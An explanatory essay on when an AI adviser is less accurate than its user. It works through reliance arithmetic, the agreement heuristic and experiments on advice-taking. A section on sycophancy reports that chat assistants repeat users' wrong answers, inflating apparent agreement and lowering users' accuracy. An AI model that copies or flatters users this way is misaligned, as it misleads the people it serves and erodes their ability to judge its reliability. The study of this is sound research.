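# When an AI adviser is less accurate than the person it advises, and how that person could find out

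## How a weaker adviser lowers a user's accuracy

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system (the AI adviser) suggests an answer and a person (the user) makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may read a scan with a program's diagnosis beside it, a loan officer may see a recommendation to lend or refuse, or an office worker may ask a chatbot which tax rule applies. Researchers often model this as a "judge-advisor system", in which the user forms an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps the first answer or changes it.

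Whether a user and an AI adviser do better together than either would alone depends on how accurate each is and on what the user does when their answers differ. An adviser is weaker if it is right less often than the user on the cases at hand. A user can still gain from a weaker adviser, but can also end up less accurate than they would have been alone, possibly without ever finding out. People disagree about how a user could find out, but they agree on the arithmetic below.

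### Accuracy, reliance and discrimination

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The user's unaided accuracy is the share of cases the user gets right without seeing the AI's advice. The AI's accuracy is the share of the same cases on which its suggestion is right. Anyone with the ground truth (correct answers that do not depend on the user or the AI) could calculate both. The third quantity is the accuracy the user believes the AI has. The user bases decisions on this belief, which can be far from the AI's actual accuracy.

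According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), whether it is appropriate to rely on an AI depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the person using it. An AI that is right 65% of the time can be less accurate than one user and more accurate than another.

Reliance is how often the user's final answer follows the AI's when the two first disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures it as the "switch fraction", the number of answers the user switched to match the AI divided by the number of initial disagreements. Counting initial agreements would make users seem to follow the AI even when its advice changed nothing. Not everyone leaves them out, so reliance figures from different experiments are often not comparable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance is acting on that party's advice.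 Trust and reliance don't always go together. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust a system and have to use it anyway.

Discrimination is the user's ability to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers take the cases where the user and the AI disagree and sort them by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes. If the user's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the user can switch and gain a right answer or keep the wrong one. If the user's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the user can keep the right answer or switch and lose it. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of the AI's correct corrections that the user accepts, and "relative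 self-reliance" is the share of its wrong suggestions that the user resists. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores about 50% on both, while someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Overreliance, in the narrow sense, means giving up a right first answer for wrong advice. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, it covers every final answer that matches wrong advice, even when the user had made the same mistake before seeing the AI. The narrow sense is better for measuring the harm that advice does, because it excludes cases where the user was already wrong.

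Miscalibrated reliance is reliance that does not match how accurate the AI is compared with the user. It describes the user's habits over many cases, unlike overreliance, which happens on a single case. Even a user with sensible habits will sometimes overrely on the AI and drop a right answer for a wrong one.

### An example with 100 cases

Take questions with two possible answers, so that whenever the user and the AI disagree exactly one of them is right. The user is right on 80% of cases and the AI on 65%. Suppose also that their errors are independent: the AI is right on 65% of the cases the user gets right, and on 65% of those the user gets wrong. In 100 cases, then:

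- both are right on 52 (0.80 × 0.65);
- only the user is right on 28 (0.80 × 0.35);
- only the AI is right on 13 (0.20 × 0.65);
- both are wrong on 7 (0.20 × 0.35).

The user and the AI disagree on 41 of the 100 cases. Suppose the user follows the AI in half of those, regardless of who is right. The user keeps the 52 right answers they share, keeps 14 of the 28 that only the user had, and gains 6.5 of the 13 that only the AI had. The user's accuracy therefore drops from 80% to 72.5%. Researchers define "human–AI synergy" as the accuracy of the pair minus the accuracy of the better of the two alone, which here is minus 7.5 percentage points. Overreliance in the narrow sense, where the user gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, accounts for 14 of the 100 cases. The traditional count would be 21, because it also includes the 7 cases on which both were wrong from the start.

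For the general condition, let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the user follows the AI when it is right, and *q* the share in which the user follows it when it is wrong. Then

final accuracy = 0.80 + 0.13*p* − 0.28*q*.

The advice raises the user's accuracy only if 0.13*p* is larger than 0.28*q*, which means that *p* must be more than 0.28/0.13, or about 2.15, times *q*. A user who accepts 60% of the AI's correct suggestions and 20% of its wrong ones has a ratio of 3, and their accuracy rises from 80% to 82.2%. If the user instead accepts 40% of the wrong suggestions, the ratio is 1.5 and their accuracy falls to 76.6%, even though they are still more likely to accept a correct suggestion than a wrong one. Because *p* cannot exceed 1, a user who accepts more than about 46% of the AI's wrong suggestions loses accuracy even if they accept all of its correct ones.

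With independent errors there is a shortcut to the break-even ratio: divide the user's odds of being right by the AI's. The user's odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and the AI's are 65 to 35, or about 1.86. For the same 80% user, other advisers give these results:

| AI's accuracy | Cases on which the two disagree | User's accuracy after following half the disagreements at random | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
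| 50% | 50% | 65% | 4.00 |
| 65% | 41% | 72.5% | 2.15 |
| 75% | 35% | 77.5% | 1.33 |
| 80% | 32% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 26% | 85% | 0.44 |

A user can gain accuracy from a stronger adviser even without telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice, which is how the last user in the table gains 5 points. With a weaker adviser, the user has to be able to tell them apart to benefit, and has to do so more reliably as the accuracy gap grows.

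The calculation assumes independent errors for simplicity. Real errors probably overlap more than that, since some cases are hard for everyone, and more overlap makes it harder for the user to break even. If the AI alone is right on just 5 cases in 100, the user alone must be right on 20, because their accuracies differ by 15 points, and the break-even ratio rises to 4. Even if the AI is right on every case the user misses, the ratio is 1.75. A user who settles disagreements by coin toss loses 7.5 points of accuracy, half the gap, however much the errors overlap.

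If a user can't tell when the AI is right, the right amount of reliance on this adviser is none. Each increase of ten percentage points in how often the user follows the AI when they disagree lowers the user's accuracy by one and a half points. The AI is right in 13 of the 41 disagreements, or 32%, and a user who follows it in 32% of them ends up with an accuracy of about 75%.

If users follow the AI more often when it is right, or more often when it is wrong, their rate of reliance alone is a poor guide to their final accuracy. Someone who follows the AI in half of the 41 disagreements could end up with an accuracy anywhere from 59.5% to 85.5%, depending on which half. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point. If an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two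 thirds of cases, their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%. This range is wider partly because the paper doesn't specify the user's unaided accuracy and counts all cases, including those where the user and the AI agree.

When a user and an AI disagree, the user's beliefs about how accurate each of them is determine whose answer it makes sense to follow. Someone who knows that they are right 80% of the time, and believes that the AI is right 90% of the time, should expect the AI to be right in about 69% of their disagreements, so it is sensible to follow it every time. If the AI's real accuracy is 65%, the user's accuracy also falls to 65%, a loss of 15 points, even if the user is attentive and reasons correctly. Underestimating oneself can cause the same loss. A user who correctly puts the AI's accuracy at 65%, but thinks their own is 60%, will also defer every time. *Knowing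 About Knowing* measured such errors in self-assessment by asking participants to estimate how many answers they had got right and subtracting the actual number.

### Why the loss can go unnoticed

Over 200 cases, the coin-tossing user changes their answer to the AI's about 41 times. Of those changes, 28 replace a right answer with a wrong one, and 13 replace a wrong answer with a right one. They can look the same to the user, because wrong suggestions appear in the same format as right ones. Sometimes a wrong suggestion will be implausible enough to notice, which gives the user some ability to tell right and wrong suggestions apart. Whether users can do this well enough is one of the main points in dispute, and in experiments people have followed wrong advice that they would have done better to ignore.

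A user can't tell who is less accurate by counting disagreements. A user who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 65% of the time on 41% of cases, and the figure is the same if their accuracies are swapped. Yet the user should mostly ignore the advice when the adviser is less accurate and mostly take it when the adviser is more accurate.

The user and the AI initially agree on 59 cases in 100. After the user gives way on half of the rest, they agree on nearly 80. A manager who checked only how often staff and the AI agree might conclude that the AI was working well. Agreement may also make people less careful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less closely.

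Detecting that a user gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one requires both the user's first answer and the ground truth. Experimenters arrange to have both. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A form that stores only the final decision doesn't record the first answer. If the AI's suggestion is on the screen from the beginning, the user may never form an independent answer, and the loss is then a correct answer the user would have given without the AI.

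The mistakes a user discovers give little sign that the adviser is lowering their accuracy. The user in the example would have made 20 mistakes in 100 cases alone and now makes 27 or 28, but each looks like the kind of mistake the user has always made. Many mistakes are never discovered. As Jakubik and colleagues note, in real decisions people see the outcome only of the option they chose, so a lender who turns down an applicant on the AI's advice does not learn whether that applicant would have repaid.

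### Where weaker advisers still occur in late 2026

The leading AI models now outperform most people on many tasks, and they are seldom less accurate than the user on textbook questions. But the definition of a weaker adviser concerns a particular user and the cases at hand, so a model that does well on average can still be the weaker adviser for some users and cases.

The clearest case of a person being more accurate than an AI adviser is when the person knows something the AI does not. A nurse who has watched a patient all night, or a shop manager who knows that the road outside closes next week, can be right because of information that nobody gave the AI. Greater general ability can only partly make up for a missing fact. Narrow tools have this problem by design. The lending model that Jakubik and colleagues built for their experiment used 6 of the 150 features in its dataset. Their participants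 saw the same 6, but a loan officer with the whole file would have had much more information than the model.

An AI's poor accuracy on cases unlike its training data is harder to spot, because good performance on other cases can hide it. For example, an AI might be right on 95% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, where one case in ten is unusual. Its overall accuracy is then 90.5%. A user who is right on 80% of both kinds would be more accurate overall by always following the AI, but would lose 30 points on the unusual cases. If other people handle the routine cases and this user gets the unusual ones, the AI is less accurate than the user on nearly everything they see.

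Cost also matters, because many people do not use a leading model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 60 on the benchmarking firm's composite index of AI ability. In the same month, the firm gave Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from Thinking Machines, a score of 20 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some cheaper models still score well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and costs a quarter as much per token as the company's GPT-6.2 Astra. Index scores do not translate into accuracy on any particular job, but they show how much the models available in a single month can differ in ability.

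The last source of weak advice is guessing, which occurs in the best models too. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and also records whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the fact. At the start of November 2026, the highest accuracy on the results page was 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis had measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The September figures are only roughly comparable with the later ones because the test version changed, but the spread is very large.

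A model's hallucination rate is the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate matters a great deal to users, because they keep their first answer when the model declines but may abandon it when the model guesses. Suppose a specialist is right on 80% of questions in their field and a model on 50%, their errors are independent, and the specialist follows the model in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. If the model declines every question it cannot answer correctly, the specialist's accuracy rises to 85%. If it answers all of those questions wrongly, the specialist's accuracy falls to 65%. If partial answers count as refusals, a hallucination rate of 4% gives about 84%, 11% gives 83%, 51% gives 75% and 92% gives 67%. At a rate of 25%, the specialist's accuracy stays at 80%.

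The 50% and 80% figures are both assumptions. A product that searches the web before answering may do better than a test of recall would suggest, and the 80% describes somebody who knows the subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with access to the web. An AI that got half of those questions right would be less accurate than the experts but more accurate than the non-experts.

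## The view that users can judge an adviser without being told the answers

A user who is never told the correct answers still has their own first answer and some sense of how likely it is to be right. On the optimistic view, these are enough to detect a less accurate adviser. People give little weight to advice that conflicts with their own opinion, notice some implausible answers, and lose trust in an adviser who keeps contradicting them on cases they are sure of. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with human or simulated human advisers, but a smaller number have tested the same ideas with AI.

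### Discounting and implausible answers

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) uses the term "egocentric discounting" for people's habit of giving an adviser's estimate less weight than one they have already formed themselves. A later paper, *Seeking advice*, calls this the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgments. Averaging the two estimates usually works better, so researchers have often treated discounting as a mistake.

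The same habit limits the damage when the adviser is weaker. The 80% user in the earlier example loses 7.5 percentage points of accuracy by following the 65% adviser in a random half of their disagreements, but only 3 by following it in a random fifth. Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting on similar grounds, arguing that people in advice experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but that trusting others too much outside the laboratory can have very bad consequences.

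Discounting advice doesn't help the user judge the adviser, though. If the AI were right on 90% of cases, a user who followed it in a fifth of their disagreements would gain 2 percentage points, while following it every time would gain 10. To do better, the user has to treat good and bad advisers differently. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of their advisers quickly, and that an adviser can easily lose a good reputation. But they studied learning from feedback, so their results don't show what people do without it.

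Users can reject advice that looks wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, cite earlier research in which people gave advice less weight the further it lay from their own opinion. If wrong suggestions are far-fetched more often than right ones, this habit helps users tell them apart. Suppose the 80% user rejects every suggestion that looks implausible, follows a fixed share of the rest, and never mistakes a right suggestion for an implausible one. To be as accurate with the 65% adviser as they would be alone, the user has to spot about 54% of the wrong suggestions when the two disagree. With an adviser that is right only half the time, the figure is 75%.

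Some errors don't look implausible. An omission, for example, doesn't conflict with anything the user already believes. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered them GPT-4 plans from which the researchers had removed a key step. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information. Participants could also open the AI's plan before writing anything, so some may have had no first answer to compare it with. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves.

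### Learning from agreement

Even when no single suggestion looks wrong, a user can judge an adviser's accuracy by how often it agrees with them, a method called the agreement heuristic. On a question with two possible answers, two judges who are each usually right will agree more often than not, and a more accurate adviser will agree with the user more often than a less accurate one. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people refine this heuristic by considering how confident they are in their own answers. If a user is rightly 95% sure of an answer and the adviser contradicts it, the adviser has a 5% chance of being right, and the user should considerably lower their estimate of its accuracy. If the user was only 55% sure, the adviser has a 45% chance of being right, and the disagreement is weak evidence either way.

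In a test of this, 46 people looked at two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which contained more. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. After each answer, one of four simulated advisers, each with a photograph and a voice, gave an opinion, and the participant could then revise their answer and their confidence. Two of the advisers were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%, so each participant had some advisers who were more accurate than they were and some who were less accurate. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard no tone.

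Participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent and shifted their own confidence further in response to those advisers' opinions. The researchers found no reliable difference in this between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Participants also gave more weight to advisers who sounded sure only when they were right than to advisers who sounded sure regardless.

The evidence from the no-feedback group alone, which contained 23 people, is weaker. The accurate advisers influenced these people significantly more, but the difference in competence ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). With groups this small, the lack of a reliable difference between the feedback and no-feedback groups doesn't show that feedback had no effect.

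Jaquiery, in *Psychology of advisor choice*, ran a similar experiment online, which may be the best evidence for the optimistic view. The 50 people analysed were right on about 71% of the dot displays. Without feedback on their answers, they got advice from one adviser who was right 80% of the time and another who was right 60% of the time. With the weaker adviser, their accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point. Following that adviser in a random half of their disagreements would have lowered it by 5.5 points, so they avoided most of that loss, whether by discounting the advice or by keeping the answers they were sure of. With the stronger adviser, their accuracy rose by about 3 points.

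When these participants could choose an adviser, they picked the more accurate one 57% of the time. That was reliably better than chance, but they picked whichever adviser appeared at the top of the screen 65% of the time.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of agents who used agreement and their own confidence to learn whom to trust. When the agents' errors were independent, advice from a much less accurate group lowered accuracy, but it did so less for agents who weighted advice by the trust they had learned. So theory and experiment both suggest that people can learn something useful about an adviser without being told the answers, if their errors and the adviser's are independent.

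### What an agreement rate can reveal

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability *a*, the AI is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability *ab*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Therefore

agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Pescetelli and Yeung use this formula to show what happens if a user treats the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy. To a user who is right on 80% of cases, an adviser with 65% accuracy appears to be right on 59%, and one with 90% accuracy on 74%. The user underestimates both advisers but still ranks them correctly. Participants in the dots experiments only needed to rank advisers, because they had several to compare.

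A user with a single AI adviser must instead decide whether the AI is less accurate than they are. Their agreement rate alone can't settle this, because swapping *a* and *b* in the formula doesn't change the rate. With accuracies of 80% and 65%, it is 59% whether the user or the AI is the more accurate one.

The user can break the symmetry by knowing their own accuracy. Solving the formula for the AI's accuracy gives, for any user who is right more than half the time,

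*b* = (agreement rate + *a* − 1) / (2*a* − 1).

From 59% agreement, a user who knows that they are right on 80% of cases can work out that the AI is right on 0.39/0.60, or 65%. A user who believes that they are right on only 60% will get 0.19/0.20, or 95%. The same observations therefore lead one user to ignore the AI and the other to follow it every time:

| User's belief about their own accuracy | AI accuracy implied by 59% agreement | How the AI seems to the user |
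|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | Much stronger |
| 65% | 80% | Stronger |
| 70% | 72.5% | Slightly stronger |
| 75% | 68% | Weaker |
| 80% | 65% | Weaker |
| 90% | 61% | Much weaker |

A person who estimates their own accuracy at above about 71% will conclude that the AI is less accurate than they are. Someone who is right on 80% of cases can therefore underestimate themselves by almost 9 points and still reach the correct conclusion. Overestimating themselves does no harm here, since it only makes them ignore an adviser they should mostly ignore anyway, but it would do harm if the adviser were more accurate than they are.

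Participants in the dots experiments were given information about their own accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung showed everyone, including the no-feedback group, their overall accuracy after each block of trials, and Jaquiery began with 120 practice trials on which people learned whether they had been right. "Without feedback" in these experiments meant without feedback on the answers participants gave with the advisers' help. A user who has never checked any of their own work has less information about their accuracy than these participants had.

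The method also needs many cases. After 100 cases with 59% agreement, a 95% confidence interval for the AI's accuracy runs from about 49% to 81%, even if the user knows their own accuracy exactly. So the user can't yet rule out that the AI is as accurate as they are. After 400 cases, the interval narrows to between 57% and 73%.

Less accurate users need more cases still. For a user who is right on 80% of cases, a 10-point difference in the AI's accuracy changes the agreement rate by 6 points. For one who is right on 60%, it changes the rate by only 2, and someone who guesses at random will agree with every adviser half the time. This may explain a result that otherwise counts against the optimistic view. Jaquiery repeated the experiment with questions about whether historical events happened before or after a given date. People who got no feedback showed no preference for the more accurate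 adviser, choosing it 45% of the time, while people with feedback chose it 67% of the time. Participants were right on about 60% of these questions and saw each adviser on only 14 of them. At that accuracy, the better adviser would agree with them on about half a question more than the worse one, which nobody could be expected to notice. (The accurate adviser was also always at the top of the screen, so the position may have affected these choices.)

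Users' confidence in their own answers may not show them whether they or the AI is more accurate. Suppose a user who is 80% accurate feels sure about half of their answers, and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. An AI that is 65% accurate will agree with 63.5% of the sure answers and 54.5% of the unsure ones. Now suppose the user is 65% accurate, with 75% of their sure answers and 55% of the rest correct, and the AI is right on 80% of both kinds. The AI will agree with 65% of the sure answers and 53% of the unsure ones, so each rate differs by only 1.5 points from the first case. A user who assumes they are nearly always right when they feel sure will estimate the AI's accuracy at about 65% in both cases, which is 15 points too low in the second.

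To tell the situations apart, the user must know how often they are right when they feel sure, which requires the correct answers for at least some past cases. A third judge whose errors are independent of both the user's and the adviser's would also help distinguish the situations.

Questions with many possible answers are easier in one respect, because a user and an AI that are both wrong will rarely give the same wrong answer. Agreement is then mostly a sign that both are right. The agreement rate is close to *ab*, or 52% in the example, and a user who wrongly believes that they are right on 60% of cases will infer 87% for the AI instead of 95%. Swapping *a* and *b* still leaves the agreement rate unchanged, so it doesn't show which of the two is more accurate.

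### When the adviser makes the same mistakes

Everything above depends on the judges making independent errors. Two judges who use the same information, or share a misconception, will also agree when they are both wrong, and the user cannot tell this from agreement on a correct answer.

Pescetelli and Yeung designed their second experiment to separate agreement from accuracy. Another 46 people judged dots with four advisers, who were right on either 80% or 60% of trials and agreed with the participant's first answer on either 80% or 60% of trials, in every combination. The adviser with low accuracy and high agreement usually repeated the participant's mistakes. In ten typical trials, the participant would get three wrong, and this adviser would endorse an average of 2.5 of those wrong answers. The accurate adviser with low agreement would endorse only 0.5, giving the participant many more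 chances to correct a mistake.

Without feedback, people rated advisers who agreed with them more as more competent, and the ratings did not track accuracy. Accuracy had some influence on how far the advice moved them, but agreement had more. Even people who heard a tone after every wrong answer gave somewhat higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more, which suggests that people both like agreement for its own sake and use it as evidence.

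In principle, these participants could have caught the problem. If errors are independent, a user who is right on 70% of cases can't agree with any adviser on more than 70% of them, because even a perfect adviser will disagree whenever the user is wrong. Agreement on 80% of trials is therefore a sign of shared errors, unless the user is more accurate than they think. When agreement exceeds the user's own accuracy, the user should suspect that the adviser's errors aren't independent of their own, rather than take the agreement as evidence that the adviser is accurate.

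The rule catches only extreme cases, though. In the version of the example with overlapping errors, only the user is right on 20 cases in 100 and only the AI on 5. They agree on the other 75, which is below the user's accuracy, so the rule doesn't apply. The formula then gives an AI accuracy of 92%. Even a user who knows their own accuracy exactly and does the sums correctly will conclude that the AI is much more accurate than they are, when it is actually less accurate. If they then follow it in every disagreement, their accuracy will fall by 15 percentage points.

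Confidence can also mislead users about which adviser is useful. In Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment, all three advisers were right on 70% of trials and agreed with the participant equally often, but they differed in when they agreed. One agreed more when the participant was right and felt sure, another agreed more when the participant was right but felt unsure, and the third's agreement did not depend on how sure the participant felt. Participants who received feedback gave the highest ratings to the second adviser, who supported them when help was most useful, while those without feedback rated the first adviser highest. The difference between those two advisers' ratings was not statistically significant in the no-feedback group, but the reversal between the groups was.

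People do not always prefer an adviser who agrees with them. Jaquiery let people choose between an adviser who was right 80% of the time and one who was right about 63% of the time but agreed with them more often. People without feedback were predicted to prefer the agreeable adviser, but they chose the accurate one 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. About half of them had a clear preference, and they were split fairly evenly between the two advisers. In a version with historical dates, people without feedback again divided about equally, while people with feedback chose the accurate adviser 81% of the time. Some users apparently seek out an adviser who disagrees with them, but on this evidence a user without feedback is about as likely to choose the less accurate adviser as the more accurate one.

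### The agreement heuristic with AI advisers

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge machine learning models in the same way. They recruited 301 people online to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final one. For the first 20 cases, the researchers used ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. They chose the model's answers to create three versions, which agreed with the pilot majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. Every version was right on 70% of them, and the people making predictions never learned how accurate the model was.

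People then judged ten harder cases, on which all three versions gave the same advice. Those who had seen more agreement earlier were more likely to switch to the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also believed the model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

People relied most on the version that agreed with the majority answer 100% of the time. The majority answer was right on 14 of the 20 cases, so a typical participant was about as accurate as this model. If their errors had been independent, the two would have agreed on about 58% of cases. Instead, the model made every mistake the majority made, so on these cases it was useless as a check on a typical participant's answers.

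In a second experiment, with 466 people, the model agreed with the majority on 50% or 80% of the early cases, and the researchers then told participants whether it had been right on 50% or 80% of them. People's reliance on the model depended on the stated accuracy, and earlier agreement had no clear effect. So people seem to use agreement as a substitute for accuracy information, and largely stop using it once they are told the accuracy.

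A third experiment suggests that users who are unsure of themselves are the least protected against an inaccurate adviser. Lu and Yin varied whether people felt confident on the cases where they agreed with the model, and on those where they disagreed. Disagreeing on cases they felt confident about made people rely on the model less if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases they felt confident about, but made no difference if they had agreed with it on cases they were unsure about. The optimistic view depends on users treating disagreement as a warning when they are confident in their own answer, and this second group did not react to it.

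Not every experiment finds that agreement increases reliance on AI. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. They arranged for an algorithm to match each person on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. More agreement had little effect on how often people later followed the algorithm. When people got no feedback, reliance rose somewhat from low to medium agreement, but not from medium to high.

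The result may differ from Lu and Yin's because the researchers used different cases. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so the algorithm's agreement with them on those cases was no evidence that it was accurate, and they may have been right not to read much into it. Fogliato and colleagues also told everyone that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave participants another basis for judging it. Without feedback, agreement did make people more confident in their own predictions. That is a problem for anyone judging an AI from their own estimated accuracy, because the AI's answers can change the estimate.

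### Assistants that repeat the user's answer

A conventional prediction model gives the same answer whatever the user thinks, but a chatbot's answer may depend on the user's opinion, because the user has often stated it before the chatbot replies. Researchers call the tendency of language models to side with the user, even when the user is wrong, "sycophancy". It creates false agreement for someone relying on the agreement heuristic, because the assistant appears to confirm an answer that it has partly copied from them.

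*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) looked for this in real conversations. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final one. The researchers compared the participants' rankings and the assistant's recommendations with rankings by experts. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, and the more wrong items they had included, the more wrong items the assistant recommended. Users' final rankings were less accurate when the assistant repeated a larger share of their errors.

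These are correlations, and some of the overlap could have another cause, such as items that mislead both people and language models. A cleaner test would compare the assistant's advice with what it recommends when it hasn't seen the user's ranking. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a model may reuse items because they are prominent in the conversation, without any tendency to please. Copied errors inflate agreement either way, so the cause hardly matters to the user. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may copy more or less. The experiment did not test whether users noticed the copying, but the paper cites 2026 work by Bo and colleagues in which users often failed to recognise that a sycophantic assistant was misleading them.

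A little copying can make a less accurate assistant look more accurate than the user. Suppose an assistant repeats the answer of the user, who is right 80% of the time, in 30% of cases and answers independently, with 65% accuracy, in the rest. Copying raises the assistant's accuracy to 69.5%, but it also raises the agreement rate from 59% to 71%, from which a user applying the formula will infer an accuracy of about 86%. The copied answers do no direct harm, because the user would have given them anyway, but they give the user reason to trust the assistant when the two disagree. The assistant is still wrong in 68% of disagreements, so a user who follows it every time will fall from 80% accuracy to 69.5%.

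In this example, the assistant starts to look stronger than the user once it copies more than about 22% of the user's answers. Their agreement reveals the copying only when it exceeds the user's own accuracy, which happens once the assistant copies more than 51%.

An assistant can't copy an answer it hasn't seen, so a user can remove this source of agreement by asking the question before giving an opinion. Errors that the two share for other reasons will remain. Koyuturk and colleagues taught some participants a version of this method, advising them to keep their assumptions out of their prompts, ask for critical evaluation and request evidence. The assistant was then much less likely to put these participants' wrong items at the same places in its ranking than it was with participants who had learned only general prompting skills. The overall share of their errors that it repeated was not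 significantly lower.

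## The view that users are misled and cannot tell

The advisers in the dots experiments gave only an opinion and sometimes a level of confidence. A chatbot also gives reasons, and can produce fluent ones for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. On the pessimistic view, users who never see the correct answers therefore have no dependable way to notice that an adviser is less accurate than they are. They follow whatever sounds convincing, and may end up surer of a wrong answer than they were of the right one.

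### Evidence from before chatbots

Doubts about users' judgement predate chatbots. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would be arrested again or miss their court date, and another 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person made 40 predictions and, in most conditions, saw a statistical model's estimate. Afterwards, participants said how confident they had been and how accurate they thought the model was.

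Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting the model's estimate in each of two tasks, for ten conditions in total. More confident people did not make reliably better predictions in any condition, and no condition led people to reliably rate the model higher when it had performed better. A few of these relationships went in the opposite direction. There was only one condition in which the model influenced people more on the cases where its estimate was better.

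This is weaker evidence about advisers less accurate than the people they advise than it may seem, because the model was more accurate than the participants on average, and most people who followed it benefited. Everyone doing a task also used the same model. Its accuracy varied between participants only because they saw different sets of 40 cases, and they probably couldn't have noticed such small differences. The result about people's own accuracy matters more here, because the agreement heuristic depends on people knowing how accurate they are.

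One group learned the true outcome after each prediction and did worse than people who saw only the model's estimate. Many in this group reacted to the yes-or-no outcomes by moving their predictions towards 0% or 100%, which made their errors much larger when they were wrong.

### Building up a record over four conversations

The fullest test of the pessimistic view with chatbots is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). The researchers wanted questions that people often get wrong, and participants in the first two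 experiments answered 49% correctly, about the same as guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. In Experiments 1 and 2, they covered two questions the participant had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, all with high confidence. The adviser argued for the right answer on all four questions, on two or on none, depending on the participant's group.

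The fifth conversation measured how far participants relied on the adviser, which now always argued against their first answer. Jones and colleagues counted the adviser as successful if the participant ended up choosing its answer. Because an unsure participant might switch anyway, the researchers compared the success rate with a chance baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence beforehand. The baseline falls from one half for a participant with no confidence to zero for one who is certain.

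In Experiment 1, with 123 participants, people learned the correct answer after every conversation. In Experiment 2, with 128, they never did. The final question in both was one that the participant had felt very unsure about, and the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. This table gives the adviser's success rate on the final question in all four experiments:

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
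|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied on the adviser less if it had been wrong before. Even so, 61% were persuaded by the adviser that had been wrong four times out of four, compared with a chance baseline that averaged 40%. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

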